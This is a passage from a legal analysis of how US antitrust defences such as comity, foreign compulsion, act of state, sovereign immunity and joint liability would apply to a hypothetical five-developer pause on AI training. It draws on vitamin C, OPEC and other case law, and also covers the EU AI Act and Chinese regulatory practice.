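The Second Circuit refused to rehear the case in October 2021, and on 21 March 2022 the buyers asked the Supreme Court to review it. According to SCOTUSblog, they asked whether judges may reinterpret the Sherman Act case by case with a ten-factor test, and whether a judge may look only at the face of foreign legal texts or may also consider how officials apply them. The Court's docket shows that it refused to hear the case on 3 October 2022. That left the judgment in place but did not signify approval of the decision. The Second Circuit's reasoning binds federal trial courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, but judges elsewhere may choose whether to follow it.

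*Had Enough Vitamin C?* (2021), a memorandum from the law firm Vinson & Elkins, said the decision could shield a narrow set of defendants whose governments take part in the case, but that other circuits might not agree. In 2024 Childress and Silberman still thought its influence on antitrust law would depend on further developments.

Appeals courts have meanwhile developed a related doctrine, under which a judge dismisses a case so that a foreign court or claims body can handle it. Silberman (2025), in *Adjudicatory Comity*, shows how differently they treat the US government's views:

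- In *Ungaro-Benages v. Dresdner Bank* (2004), the US government supported dismissal and the Eleventh Circuit agreed. The plaintiffs were suing German banks over Nazi-era seizures of property. Germany had set up a foundation to pay such claims, and the United States had promised to file a statement favouring dismissal in every suit of this kind.
- In *Cooper v. Tokyo Electric Power* (2020), the US government opposed dismissal, but the Ninth Circuit still dismissed claims by American service members over the Fukushima nuclear accident. It considered the American interest slight compared with Japan's firm objection to the case.
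- In *Reid v. Doe Run* (2024), neither government had filed a statement about claims by 1,400 Peruvians over pollution from a smelter. The Eighth Circuit let the case go on. If the doctrine exists at all, it held, judges should keep it for rare cases in which powerful diplomatic interests of both countries favour dismissal.

The Second Circuit counted the State Department's silence in favour of the Chinese exporters, but the Eighth Circuit counted the department's silence against the smelter's owners. The cases are not strictly comparable, because the Eighth Circuit was deciding whether to leave a case to foreign courts and the Second Circuit was deciding how far a US statute extends. Still, a judge sceptical of comity could easily apply the Eighth Circuit's reasoning to D.

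### Does comity reward governments that run cartels?

The legal scholar William Dodge, who urged the Supreme Court to take the case, called the 2021 decision a "get out of jail free card" for price-fixing. In *Cert Petition Challenges Second Circuit’s Comity Abstention Doctrine* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2022), he argues that the factors will almost always favour dismissal once a foreign government orders its companies to coordinate. The companies will be foreign and will have acted at home, the United States would always want the same courtesy in return, and the foreign government can create a diplomatic problem simply by objecting. Only the harm to American buyers weighs against dismissal, and in this case $54 million of actual damages was not enough. On this view, a government can protect an export cartel by passing a law that requires the coordination and filing a brief that objects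 to the lawsuit.

Dodge also objects that comity makes the limits on the compulsion defense pointless. Courts accept that defense only if the company faced a serious threat and tried in good faith to avoid the conflict, but a company that fails those tests can now seek dismissal on comity grounds instead.

The usual reply is that a dispute about another country's export policy belongs in trade diplomacy. The ministry had argued this from the start, and the Second Circuit mentioned bilateral talks and the WTO as alternatives. The best support for this view is Criddle and Fox-Decent's account of a uranium cartel in the 1970s. The Australian, Canadian, British, French and South African governments backed their producers' cartel, partly because the United States had barred American power plants from using foreign uranium. An American court entered a default judgment against cartel members. The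 two scholars point out that a judge can only apply the Sherman Act or decline to, and cannot rewrite both countries' policies into a compromise. The US government later came closer to a compromise by negotiating agreements with Australia and Canada on notice and consultation.

But diplomacy does little for buyers who have already overpaid. Private companies cannot bring WTO cases, and Shen (2021) uses the Chinese export cartels to illustrate how hard it can be to prove that a measure that violates WTO rules exists. Before the 2018 ruling, the Heritage Foundation (2018) wanted the executive branch to ask foreign governments to promise not to defend cartels that harm people abroad, but a government that profits from its cartel has little reason to agree.

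In *Strategic Comity* (2019), the legal scholar Angela Zhang argues that courts should instead defer strongly to the executive branch, which can weigh trade policy and foreign relations together. Her reason is that American interests in such cases change. For example, the US government took opposite positions on Japanese export cartels in the 1980s and on Chinese vitamin C. The drawback is that an American buyer's right to damages would depend on the government's current diplomacy.

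The worry about rewarding cartels applies less strongly to a limit on AI training. A vitamin cartel transfers money from American buyers to Chinese producers, so China has a motive to abuse comity. A training limit also withholds better models from China's own companies and military. China could still abuse comity by publishing an order, quietly letting its developers break it, and asking US courts to defer to the order as written.

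### D with Washington's support

Suppose that China has ordered D to sign the five developers' agreement, that the order covers only training in China, and that the US government supports the pause. D must first show a true conflict, which is harder than it was for the vitamin exporters because price-fixing is illegal per se, while a judge might assess the pause under the rule of reason and find it lawful. The Chinese order would then not conflict with US law. D would have to argue that the pause is lawful and, if the court disagrees, that Chinese law left it no way to comply with both countries' rules. A judge may be reluctant to decide the second argument before resolving the first, so D might have to go through much of the expensive litigation it hoped to avoid.

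If the judge does find a true conflict, D's nationality favours dismissal, but the location of the conduct is mixed. The vitamin exporters agreed among themselves in China, whereas D made its promise to two American rivals who then stopped training in the United States. Harm to American subscribers was foreseeable, which weighs against dismissal. The remedy favours dismissal, because an injunction ordering D to leave the agreement would force it to break Chinese law, and a Chinese court would be unlikely to enforce an American judgment. Reciprocity is a stronger reason to dismiss than in the vitamin case, because a US government that supports the pause would plainly want Chinese courts to respect any order it gave to A or B.

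The State Department's view would probably decide whether the court dismisses the case. Silberman considers an executive statement urging dismissal one of the two most important factors in related comity cases. The other is a remedy elsewhere, which the subscribers probably lack. If both governments asked for dismissal, D would meet much of even the Eighth Circuit's strict standard. D would need a formal filing about foreign relations, preferably from the Legal Adviser, because the Second Circuit discounted a brief from the Solicitor General and is unlikely to give more weight to a supportive speech.

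D would probably win in the Second Circuit with such a filing, and would have a good chance in the Ninth. Its chances would be worse before a judge who reads *Empagran* as ending case-by-case balancing. A new administration could also withdraw its predecessor's statement before D's appeal was over. The vitamin C case lasted from 2005 to 2022, under four presidents.

### D against Washington's wishes

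Now suppose the US government opposes the pause, perhaps because it believes China will use the time to catch up. The Chinese order, D's nationality and the harm to subscribers stay the same. The Second Circuit's reasoning on reciprocity would still help D, because that reasoning depended on what the United States would want if it gave a similar order, however unlikely it was to give one.

Foreign relations would now count heavily against dismissal. The Second Circuit had relied on China's protests only because the executive had expressed no contrary view, and Vinson & Elkins expected that guidance from the executive could lead a court to refuse dismissal. The State Department could tell the court that the lawsuit serves American policy and that any friction with China is acceptable, so the court could no longer infer from official silence that the American interest was weak.

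D would probably lose in either circuit. D's best precedent would be *Cooper*, in which the Ninth Circuit dismissed a case over the US government's objection. But that case arose from an accident in Japan, and the government's objection concerned the terms of a nuclear compensation treaty. Here, the subscribers' losses occurred in the United States and resulted from an agreement that affects a technology the US government considers strategically important.

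D's position would be even worse if the Justice Department brought the case. The Department says it already considers comity when it decides to sue, and that judges should not second-guess that decision. D could still plead foreign compulsion, a defense that does not depend on US foreign policy.

In a private lawsuit, the State Department is more likely to say nothing, because it generally stays out of such cases unless the law requires it to take part. Its silence would help D in New York, where the Second Circuit has treated it as no obstacle to dismissal. But a court that followed the Eighth Circuit would treat it as a reason to let the subscribers' case continue.

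## Do the other protections for foreign governments' acts help?

D could plead three more doctrines that limit what US courts can decide in some disputes involving foreign governments. The act of state doctrine protects the validity of a foreign government's official acts. Foreign sovereign immunity protects the government and some of the companies it owns. The political question doctrine leaves certain decisions, many of them about foreign policy, to Congress and the President. All three help most when a government made the challenged decision, but in the example pause five companies made the agreement.

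### The validity of an official act

The modern act of state doctrine comes from a dispute over Cuban sugar, *Banco Nacional de Cuba v. Sabbatino* (1964). In 1960 the Cuban government seized the property of a sugar company whose shareholders were mostly American. An American broker had agreed to buy some of the company's sugar. To get the cargo out of Cuba, the broker promised to pay a Cuban state bank, but then refused to pay. It argued that the seizure violated international law, so the sugar had never belonged to Cuba.

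Justice Harlan wrote for the Supreme Court that American courts would not examine whether the seizure was valid, because Cuba had carried it out in its own territory and no treaty set a rule for judging it. A ruling against Cuba might have interfered with the President's handling of foreign relations. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on the Act of State Doctrine* notes that the doctrine binds state courts as well as federal ones, so a state attorney general could not avoid it by suing D in a state court.

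Some judges took *Sabbatino* to cover any suit that might embarrass a foreign government. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reading in *W. S. Kirkpatrick & Co., Inc. v. Environmental Tectonics Corp., International* (1990). Kirkpatrick, an American company, won a contract to build and equip a medical centre at a Nigerian air force base. It paid a "commission" of 20% of the price, which went to Nigerian officials as bribes. A losing bidder sued for damages, and Kirkpatrick replied that proof of the bribes would also show that the contract was unlawful in Nigeria.

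Justice Scalia wrote for a unanimous Court that this did not matter, because the doctrine applies only when the outcome of a case depends on whether a foreign official act is valid. The bidder could win damages whether or not the contract was valid in Nigeria. The US government had asked for a more flexible test that would let judges dismiss especially sensitive cases, but the Court refused.

The subscribers suing over the example pause can therefore accept that the Chinese order is valid in China. They object to D's promise to its rivals, and whether that promise violates Section 1 is a question of American law. A judge could even find that D drafted the order, which might embarrass Beijing, without declaring the order invalid. The doctrine would still stop the subscribers from challenging the order's validity under Chinese law, as it stopped Interamerican, but D must prove the rest of its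 compulsion defence.

D has a better argument against an injunction than against damages. A judge who told D to leave an agreement that Chinese law required it to join would come close to treating the Chinese order as void. The subscribers could reply that the judge would only be giving D a conflicting command. The judge could avoid the problem by issuing the injunction only against A and B, whose withdrawal would give American subscribers most of what they want.

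E would struggle even to show that there was an official act, because it has no government statute, decree, order or resolution to produce. In *Alfred Dunhill v. Cuba* (1976), administrators whom the Cuban government had put in charge of seized cigar businesses refused to repay money. The Supreme Court would not treat the refusal as an act of state, partly because nobody had produced a Cuban document of this kind behind it.

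### When a developer counts as part of the state

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 generally prevents people from suing a foreign state in American courts unless one of its exceptions applies. It gives the same protection to a state's "agency or instrumentality", which can be a company. D would qualify if it were a separate legal entity under Chinese law and the Chinese state, or a province or city, owned most of its shares.

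The state must own the shares directly. The Supreme Court held in *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003) that a state's majority stake in a parent company does not make the subsidiary an instrumentality, and that ownership is judged as of the date the plaintiff sued. If a ministry owned a holding company that in turn owned D, D would have to show instead that it was an "organ" of the state. Courts then consider, among other things, whether the government created the company for a national purpose, supervises it closely and gives it exclusive rights. An order to pause would not turn a private developer into an organ of the state, any more than an ordinary safety regulation would.

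Even a company that qualifies has no immunity for its commercial activity. Under the statute, judges decide whether an activity is commercial by looking at its nature and disregarding its purpose. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Argentina had acted commercially by issuing bonds because private companies issue bonds too, even though Argentina did so to deal with a currency crisis. D's owners might support the pause to prevent a catastrophe, but judges would disregard that purpose. Private companies also train models, sell access to them and make agreements with competitors. D could argue that the pause regulates a dangerous technology, but the ministry did the regulating and D only promised to stop training.

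When the challenged conduct takes place abroad, this exception normally requires a "direct effect" in the United States. The strict "immediate consequence" test for such an effect comes from *Weltover*, and the Ninth Circuit borrowed it for the FTAIA. A state-owned D could therefore insist on that test even in the Seventh Circuit.

State ownership would also mean that a judge decided the case without a jury and could not enter a default judgment without satisfactory evidence. But a state-owned D might find it harder to avoid the court's jurisdiction. In *CC/Devas v. Antrix* (2025), the Supreme Court held that once an exception to immunity applies and the plaintiff has served the papers properly, the Act does not also require the plaintiff to show that the defendant had enough contacts with the United States. The Court held in *Halkbank v. United States* (2023) that the Act provides no immunity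 from criminal prosecution. A state-owned company might still claim that immunity under older judge-made rules.

### The oil cases

The closest test for a training limit is litigation over the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), whose members openly agree to limit oil production. In December 1978 a trade union, the International Association of Machinists, sued OPEC and its 13 member states for price-fixing. The states refused to appear, but the trial judge still held a full hearing with expert witnesses.

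The union called the states' activity price-fixing, which is commercial. The trial judge instead described it as a state setting the terms on which oil could leave its territory. That description made the activity governmental, so the states were immune. Immunity can therefore depend heavily on how a judge defines the activity.

Judge Choy (1981), in *International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers v. OPEC*, upheld the dismissal for the Ninth Circuit but relied on the act of state doctrine. Choy read that doctrine, unlike the immunity statute, as letting a judge consider the public purpose behind a seemingly commercial act. The union wanted an injunction, which would have dictated how foreign states used their own natural resources. Choy also found no international consensus against cartels of this kind.

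The judgment lists Antonin Scalia, then a law professor, among the lawyers on OPEC's side. Nine years later, his opinion in *Kirkpatrick* rejected much of the reasoning that had won the case. Transnational Litigation Blog uses the OPEC suit to illustrate how much the law on immunity and acts of state has changed since.

The Fifth Circuit's *Spectrum Stores Inc v. Citgo Petroleum Corporation* (2011) also ended in dismissal, mainly under the political question doctrine. American gasoline retailers had sued oil companies, most of them state-owned, for helping OPEC members fix prices. One complaint contained little about the states' role, but the court concluded that the production cuts described there were still government decisions.

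The test for a political question comes from *Baker v. Carr* (1962), which lists six signs. The two most important are whether the Constitution gives the issue to another branch of government and whether judges have workable legal standards for deciding it. The Fifth Circuit thought all six pointed towards dismissal. It gave weight to a brief in which four US government departments warned that the suit could disrupt oil imports and damage cooperation on counterterrorism. It held in the alternative that the act of state doctrine defeated the retailers' claims. On 3 October 2011 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Spectrum Stores, Inc. v. Citgo Petroleum Corp*.

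A more recent case involved American companies that wanted governments to limit output. In March 2020 Saudi Arabia and Russia began a price war, and oil prices collapsed. American producers asked President Trump to help end it, and in April OPEC and Russia agreed to cut production. Gasoline buyers sued the American companies.

In *D'Augusta v. American Petroleum Institute* (Nelson, 2024), the Ninth Circuit held that the political question and act of state doctrines barred the claims about the deal between governments. The buyers also alleged that the companies had privately agreed to cut output. The court accepted that it could hear this claim, but dismissed it because the complaint did not explain which companies had agreed, when or how. The pandemic also gave each company an obvious reason to produce less.

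Transnational Litigation Blog's *Suing Over the Price of Gas* agrees with the Ninth Circuit that judges cannot review a president's decision to negotiate, but criticises the rest of the court's reasoning. Antitrust law exists to disrupt cartels, so a claim does not become a political question just because it would disrupt one that matters to foreign policy. Under *Kirkpatrick*, which the Ninth Circuit never mentioned, the act of state doctrine applies only if the claim requires a court to find a foreign government's official act invalid, and the buyers did not need to show that the Russian or Saudi production limits were invalid. The post argues that the claims should instead have been dismissed under the rule that lets competitors lobby the government together.

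This criticism is hard to answer, but a trial judge in California must follow the Ninth Circuit until that court or the Supreme Court rules otherwise. D's act of state argument is therefore stronger in California than it would be under *Kirkpatrick* alone. D would compare AI's importance to national security with oil's. The subscribers would reply that the oil cases concerned governments' control over resources in their own territory, and that here five companies chose the limit.

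Since 2000, Congress has considered but never enacted bills to allow antitrust suits against oil-producing states, usually under the name No Oil Producing and Exporting Cartels Act (NOPEC). Fortune (2018) reported that a 2007 version passed the House by 345 votes to 72 and the Senate by 70 to 23, but failed because of White House opposition. According to Senator Chuck Grassley's office, a later version would have made clear that neither sovereign immunity nor the act of state doctrine blocks such suits. *Anti-OPEC Legislation Advances in Senate* (Amato, 2022) reports that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved a bill on 5 May 2022. A House bill introduced on 5 May 2023 never left committee (Congress Docket, *NOPEC*, 2023) and lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

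These bills would not apply to AI, but the Fifth Circuit used them to interpret existing law. The 2009 version would have let only the Justice Department sue, which the court took as a sign that Congress did not want private suits against OPEC. That is fairly weak evidence, since Congress had not enacted the bill.

### Limits set by states and limits set by companies

The Chinese government's involvement did not lead to the quick dismissal of two suits over mineral exports. The Eastern District of New York (2011), which was hearing the vitamin C case, described both suits as similar to that case. The first, filed in 2005, concerned magnesite. American buyers accused sixteen Chinese companies of fixing prices and controlling supply since at least April 2000. According to a 2014 opinion on Justia, the direct purchasers claimed losses of $58.9 million before trebling.

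Justia's *Animal Science Prods. Inc. v. China Minmetals Corp* (2011) records that a trial judge dismissed the magnesite case under the FTAIA, but the Third Circuit set that ruling aside. Mondaq reports that the trial court dismissed the complaint again on 24 July 2014 because Resco, the company suing for direct purchasers, had not alleged enough facts to show it was entitled to sue. That dismissal was without prejudice, so it did not prevent a new complaint. Neither dismissal rested on a protection for foreign governments' acts.

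In 2006, Resco also sued two Chinese exporters of bauxite, an aluminium ore, alleging that they had fixed prices and limited supply. Conti (2016), in *Resco Products, Inc. v. Nanchuan Minerals Group Co., Ltd*, granted the exporters' request to end the case without a trial. According to Cartel Capers, the exporters won because the Chinese government had set the export quotas and because the evidence on price showed only that the companies had charged similar amounts, not that they had agreed to do so.

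Davis Polk's *Foreign Sovereign Compulsion* adds that China's Ministry of Commerce had set the total quota since at least 2001, and that the exporters' chamber had no authority over it. The ministry did not take part in the case, although it had spent years defending the vitamin C exporters. The buyers appealed on 29 February 2016.

The bauxite ruling suggests a simpler protection than the three doctrines. As in *Fisher*, the rent ordinance case, companies that only obey a government's limit have not agreed with each other on it. But the exporters still had to litigate for ten years to win in the trial court.

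In these cases, it matters a great deal who decided how much buyers would get. If the American and Chinese governments each set a computing threshold for their own developers, subscribers who challenged the thresholds would face the same obstacles as the plaintiffs in the OPEC cases. In the example pause, the five developers chose the threshold and the length, and China then ordered D to take part, so D looks more like the vitamin C exporters than an OPEC member.

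A pause could also combine official negotiations with a private agreement. Suppose American and Chinese officials negotiate a six-month limit on new training runs, and the developers then agree among themselves to delay models they have already trained. In the Ninth Circuit, *D'Augusta* would probably protect the official negotiations and the developers' requests for them, but it would not protect the developers' additional agreement. A written agreement would also give the subscribers the evidence that the gasoline buyers lacked.

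## How would the American, European and Chinese participants each fare?

The American subscribers can sue all five developers in one case, but the court will consider each developer's defences separately. It could dismiss the claims against D and keep those against A, B and C, which might then have to pay damages to D's customers as well as their own. This section assumes that the United States has not authorised the pause.

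### A and B cannot borrow D's order

A and B train their models in the United States, and no government has told them to stop. The Chinese order is addressed to D, and China can punish only D for disobeying it. A and B could argue that the order should protect everyone who joined, because the pause is a single arrangement and China required it. But A could have refused to sign without breaking any country's law, which also means it had no true conflict to support comity abstention.

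Dismissing D would not end the case against the others, because A, B and C would still have promised one another to stop. Plaintiffs also don't have to sue everyone who took part, so the subscribers could sue A alone. In *Texas Industries, Inc. v. Radcliff Materials, Inc.* (1981), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a construction company had accused one New Orleans concrete maker of fixing prices with other firms, which it neither sued nor named.

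D's dismissal would matter more if A had agreed to the pause only with D. Wright treated obedience to a foreign order as in effect the government's own act, so A could then argue that it had agreed with a state, not a competitor. A judge might well answer that D's excuse protects only D. The argument would not help A in the example pause anyway, because A made the same promise to B.

A and B therefore have to defend the pause itself, by persuading the court to apply the rule of reason and then to accept safety as a benefit to competition.

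### Who pays when some defendants drop out

Under joint and several liability, each conspirator owes the whole loss. Easterbrook (2002), in *Paper Systems Incorporated v. Nippon Paper Industries Co., Ltd*, shows how far this rule extends. Five makers of thermal fax paper had allegedly agreed to cut output and raise prices between 1990 and 1992. One of them, Nippon Paper, sold its paper in Japan to two trading companies that nobody accused of joining the conspiracy. Only those trading companies could claim for the overcharge on Nippon Paper's sales, and they did not sue.

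The Seventh Circuit disagreed with the trial judge, who had concluded that Nippon Paper owed the American buyers nothing. The appeals court ruled that if Nippon Paper had joined the conspiracy, it was liable for the overcharge on the other four makers' sales, even to buyers who had never bought its paper. On the same principle, a subscriber who has paid only D could collect damages from A.

The earlier damages example assumed that ten million American subscribers each paid an extra two dollars a month for six months. Suppose the five developers share those subscribers as follows:

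| Developer | American subscribers | Overcharge | Trebled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 million | $48 million | $144 million |
| B | 3 million | $36 million | $108 million |
| C | 1 million | $12 million | $36 million |
| D | 1.5 million | $18 million | $54 million |
| E | 0.5 million | $6 million | $18 million |
| Total | 10 million | $120 million | $360 million |

Suppose the court dismisses D because of the Chinese order, and the subscribers agree to dismiss E because it keeps too little money in the United States to be worth pursuing. If the sales of D and E still count, A, B and C each owe the full $360 million, plus the subscribers' reasonable legal fees. The subscribers can collect that sum only once, but from whichever of the three they choose. If they collect it all from A, A pays two and a half times the trebled loss on its own sales.

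E's sales would almost certainly still count, because a plaintiff's decision to drop a defendant does not mean the defendant was innocent. D's sales are more debatable. A could argue that D only obeyed its government and never conspired, so D's customers bought from an outsider. Courts disagree about whether an outsider's customers can recover from a cartel that allowed the outsider to charge more. In 1979 the Third Circuit rejected such a claim and the Fifth Circuit accepted one. A could also argue that D would have stopped training anyway, so the agreement did not cause all of the loss to D's customers. If the court excluded all of D's sales, the bill would fall to $306 million.

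Selling through an outside reseller could also reduce total damages. In Easterbrook's example, five equal cartel members together owe $3,000 after trebling. If one of them starts selling through an independent wholesaler, and the wholesaler does not sue, the total falls to $2,400, but each member is still liable for the full amount.

A company that pays the whole judgment cannot make the others contribute. In *Texas Industries*, a concrete maker wanted three rivals to share any damages it had to pay. It had a decent fairness argument, and by then 39 states and the District of Columbia allowed some form of contribution between people who jointly caused an injury. Opponents replied that the risk of paying for everyone, which they compared to "Russian roulette", would deter companies from conspiring. The Supreme Court unanimously held that only Congress could create a right to contribution in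 antitrust cases, and Congress has not done so.

The deterrence argument is much stronger for secret price-fixing than for a safety agreement that might turn out to be lawful. The Court itself mentioned that severe penalties might discourage legitimate agreements. Joint liability adds to that risk for A, because its maximum loss depends on everyone's sales.

Settlements can increase the pressure on the remaining defendants. Courthouse News reports that a jury set damages at $400 million in a price-fixing case against the chemical company Dow. The judge trebled this to $1.2 billion, then subtracted what the other conspirators had paid to settle, which left Dow owing $1.06 billion. In the example pause, if C settled early for $10 million, A and B would still owe $350 million, although C's own trebled share was $36 million. A foreign developer with few American assets is in a good position to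 settle cheaply.

A, B and C could limit this risk by agreeing in advance to divide any judgment according to their sales, as antitrust defendants often do. D has little reason to join such an agreement if it expects the court to dismiss the claims against it. Congress has also limited liability to single damages on a company's own sales if the company reports a criminal cartel, receives leniency from the Justice Department and helps the victims. For A, those damages would be $48 million. But this applies only if the department treats the pause as a crime, and A would have little to report if the pause had been announced publicly.

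### An American developer's foreign subsidiary

Suppose A owns a laboratory in Shanghai that is a separate Chinese company subject to the Chinese order. American ownership would not rule out a compulsion defence. A law review note from the time, *International Law–Extraterritoriality–Antitrust Law–Development of the Defense of Sovereign Compulsion*, treats the Venezuelan oil case as one about an American business abroad. The Shanghai laboratory could plead compulsion for stopping its own training and, if the order required it, for signing the pause agreement.

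The order would not protect A's own promise to stop training in the United States. Having the agreement signed in Shanghai would not help much either. The Supreme Court held in *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984) that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other because they are a single enterprise, so the subscribers could not treat A's instructions to its laboratory as an illegal agreement. But if A's executives in California negotiated the pause and then stopped their own training runs, the court would treat A as a participant no matter who signed.

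A would also have to avoid using the laboratory to promise more than China required, because *Continental Ore* does not excuse choices that a government leaves to a subsidiary. A foreign order helps a subsidiary in the United States even less, because the Department of Justice does not accept the defence there. If D had a laboratory in California, the Chinese order would not excuse that laboratory for joining the pause.

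### C and the limits of the EU's powers

Assume that C has its headquarters in an EU country and sells its models across the EU. Its best chance of a compulsion defence comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces those rules and since 2 August 2026 has been able to fine companies that break them.

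Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, which gives the Act's text as of July 2026, the Commission can ask a developer to do three kinds of things:

1. Comply with certain basic duties, such as documenting its models.
2. Reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk at EU level.
3. Restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

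According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If C had a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine would be €60 million. A US judge could reasonably call that a severe penalty.

*Article 92* also lets the European Commission evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) explains that this access can extend to the model's weights and to everything the developer's own employees can see. In urgent cases, the Commission can order a developer to keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act.

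These powers would let the Commission stop C from selling a model in the EU, but probably not from training one. Article 93 does not mention training. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces a clause that excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads this exclusion as covering both the main training run and later training to improve the model before deployment.

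The Commission could argue for a broader reading. It explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that developers must tell it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. The Act therefore affects developers before release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. But a duty to report a training run does not give the Commission power to forbid it. Apollo Research argues that the Act may apply once a developer starts using an unreleased model internally. This might let the Commission limit how C uses such a model in its own research, but not ban new runs above a computing threshold.

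Even an order to keep a model off the European market would not help C much in an American court. C could obey the order and still train the model and sell it to Americans. The order also would not require C to promise A anything, so C could comply with both EU law and the Sherman Act.

C may also have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, as most of the relevant developers have. The code's safety chapter comes closer to a training limit than Article 93 does, because signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But signing is voluntary, although developers have a reason to sign because the Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Each signatory also judges its own model, so the code does not require C to stop at the same time as its rivals.

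However, if C offers during talks with the Commission to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding by a formal decision. It can reopen the case if C breaks the commitment. C would then have a legal obligation, but one that it had proposed. The subscribers would say that C chose the terms, and C would answer that the Commission would otherwise have imposed something stricter. C's answer would be much more convincing if the Commission had already threatened specific measures in writing.

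C could even face a competition case at home. The EU's founding treaty expressly bans agreements between companies that limit technical development, unless they meet conditions for an exemption. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the agreement. Like the carmakers, A, B and C would be holding back improvements they could make. C could argue that preventing a catastrophe justifies the pause, but since EU law might forbid the agreement, C could hardly tell a US judge that EU law required it.

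C is therefore in nearly the same position as A and B. Its European headquarters and training sites would help it slightly in a comity analysis, but under *Hartford Fire* a court would not reach that analysis if C was free to refuse.

### How China directs its developers

Chinese authorities direct AI companies by publishing rules, deciding which services may reach the public, and giving private instructions. D and E could ask a US court to consider all three, but published rules are much easier to prove than private instructions.

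China's published rules include the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, adopted in July 2023. According to *Antitrust in artificial intelligence infrastructure* (Zheng, 2025), the Measures impose wide-ranging obligations on both providing and using generative AI. They include rules about training data but exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China. Like the EU's AI Act, they mostly regulate what reaches the public and would not by themselves require D to stop training, so D needs the separate order that the example pause assumes.

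D could prove that order fairly easily by giving the court an official copy and a translation. Since China joined the Apostille Convention in November 2023, one standard certificate has been enough to show that such a document is genuine. If the order came first and required D to sign the agreement or face severe penalties, D has a good case for compulsion and a better one for comity, at least over training in China.

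Registration gives officials a less visible way to apply pressure. A company generally has to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers the Chinese public an AI service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had registered about 300 generative AI services by the end of 2024. It publishes lists of the services but not its discussions with the companies.

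Suppose an official tells E that its next model will not receive approval unless E joins the pause. This would be a serious threat to a company with mostly Chinese customers. A US court could confirm that E needed the approval and received it soon after signing, but those facts alone would not show whether the official had made joining the pause a condition, because registration can take a long time for ordinary reasons. E would need messages, meeting notes or testimony from someone who was there. With such evidence, it could compare itself to the Venezuelan oil producers, whose government also controlled their permission to sell.

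Private instructions given without any formal procedure are even harder to prove. In August 2025 Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip, particularly for government work. The following month the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told large companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D chip. The authorities had not published a ban. The reports relied on unnamed sources, and an outsider could not easily tell advice from an order.

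If E relied on similar press reports about the pause, the subscribers would object that the reports were hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements by people they could not cross-examine. Testimony from a manager who had attended the meeting would be much better evidence. The manager could repeat an official's command in court, because E would be trying to prove that the official gave the command, not that anything in it was true. But the manager would still have to explain what E expected to happen if it refused.

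Chinese law could make this evidence difficult to produce. The Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval, so E might need permission from the government that gave the instruction. US courts do not automatically excuse a company from producing documents when a foreign law forbids it, and the Department of Justice takes the same view in its own investigations. E could therefore face a penalty in China for producing its notes or in the United States for withholding them.

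E has a further problem with comity. China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict the development of new technology or products, with some exceptions, including one for the public interest. A judge who followed the Second Circuit and read Chinese law at face value would find a published law against the kind of agreement E joined and no published order requiring it. E could reply that private instructions from officials matter more in practice. But the Second Circuit's approach helped the vitamin C exporters because the published texts supported them, and here the texts support the subscribers.

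### If the facts were different

If D and E had drafted the Chinese order themselves, the subscribers would rely on *Sisal Sales*. In that case, American banks that wanted to sell their sisal fibre at a high price had obtained favourable laws in Mexico. Justice McReynolds stressed that the banks had made their agreement in the United States and carried it out there. The case therefore involved more than a foreign government doing what private companies had asked.

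On this reasoning, drafting the order would not itself be the violation. Drafting it would weaken D's compulsion defence more than its comity argument, because the Second Circuit cared mainly about what Chinese law required. A published order that also named E could help E, even if E had written part of it, because E would then have a document to show the court. *Sisal Sales* would be most dangerous for A and B if they had helped to write the order. They would then closely resemble the banks in that case, as American companies that used a foreign government to support an agreement affecting their own market.

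The order might also arrive late. Suppose the pause began on 1 January and China ordered D to take part on 1 March. D would have no compulsion defence for the first two months, when it took part voluntarily. If the loss accumulated evenly, those months would account for $40 million of the $120 million total, and trebling would raise that $40 million to $120 million. The subscribers would claim the rest too, arguing that D's promise in January had persuaded A and B to stop for the full six months. D could answer that it was not free to withdraw after 1 March, but its January promise would still be a cause of the later loss.

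China might try to solve this by declaring that D had been under orders from the start. *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (Delrahim, Finch and colleagues, 2019) describes how Ontario did something similar for an agreement about beer. In 2000 the province's liquor board agreed with a retail chain, owned mainly by large brewers, not to sell beer in packs of more than six, with some exceptions. The agreement stayed secret until 2014. A year later, after the brewers threatened legal action if the province changed the rule, Ontario passed a law under which the board "is deemed to have been directed" to make the agreement and the chain is deemed to have had authority to make it.

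A small American brewer sued the two large brewing groups behind the chain. The US government told the Seventh Circuit that a court could not condemn the six-pack rule without declaring Ontario's official acts invalid. But the government thought the brewer could pursue its complaints about the companies' separate conduct, such as the chain's employees falsely telling customers that the brewer's beer was out of stock. D could cite the government's first point, but Ontario's liquor board had been a party to the beer agreement from the beginning, whereas only private companies agreed to the pause in January. A judge could accept that the Chinese declaration was valid in China and still find that nobody had forced D to sign.

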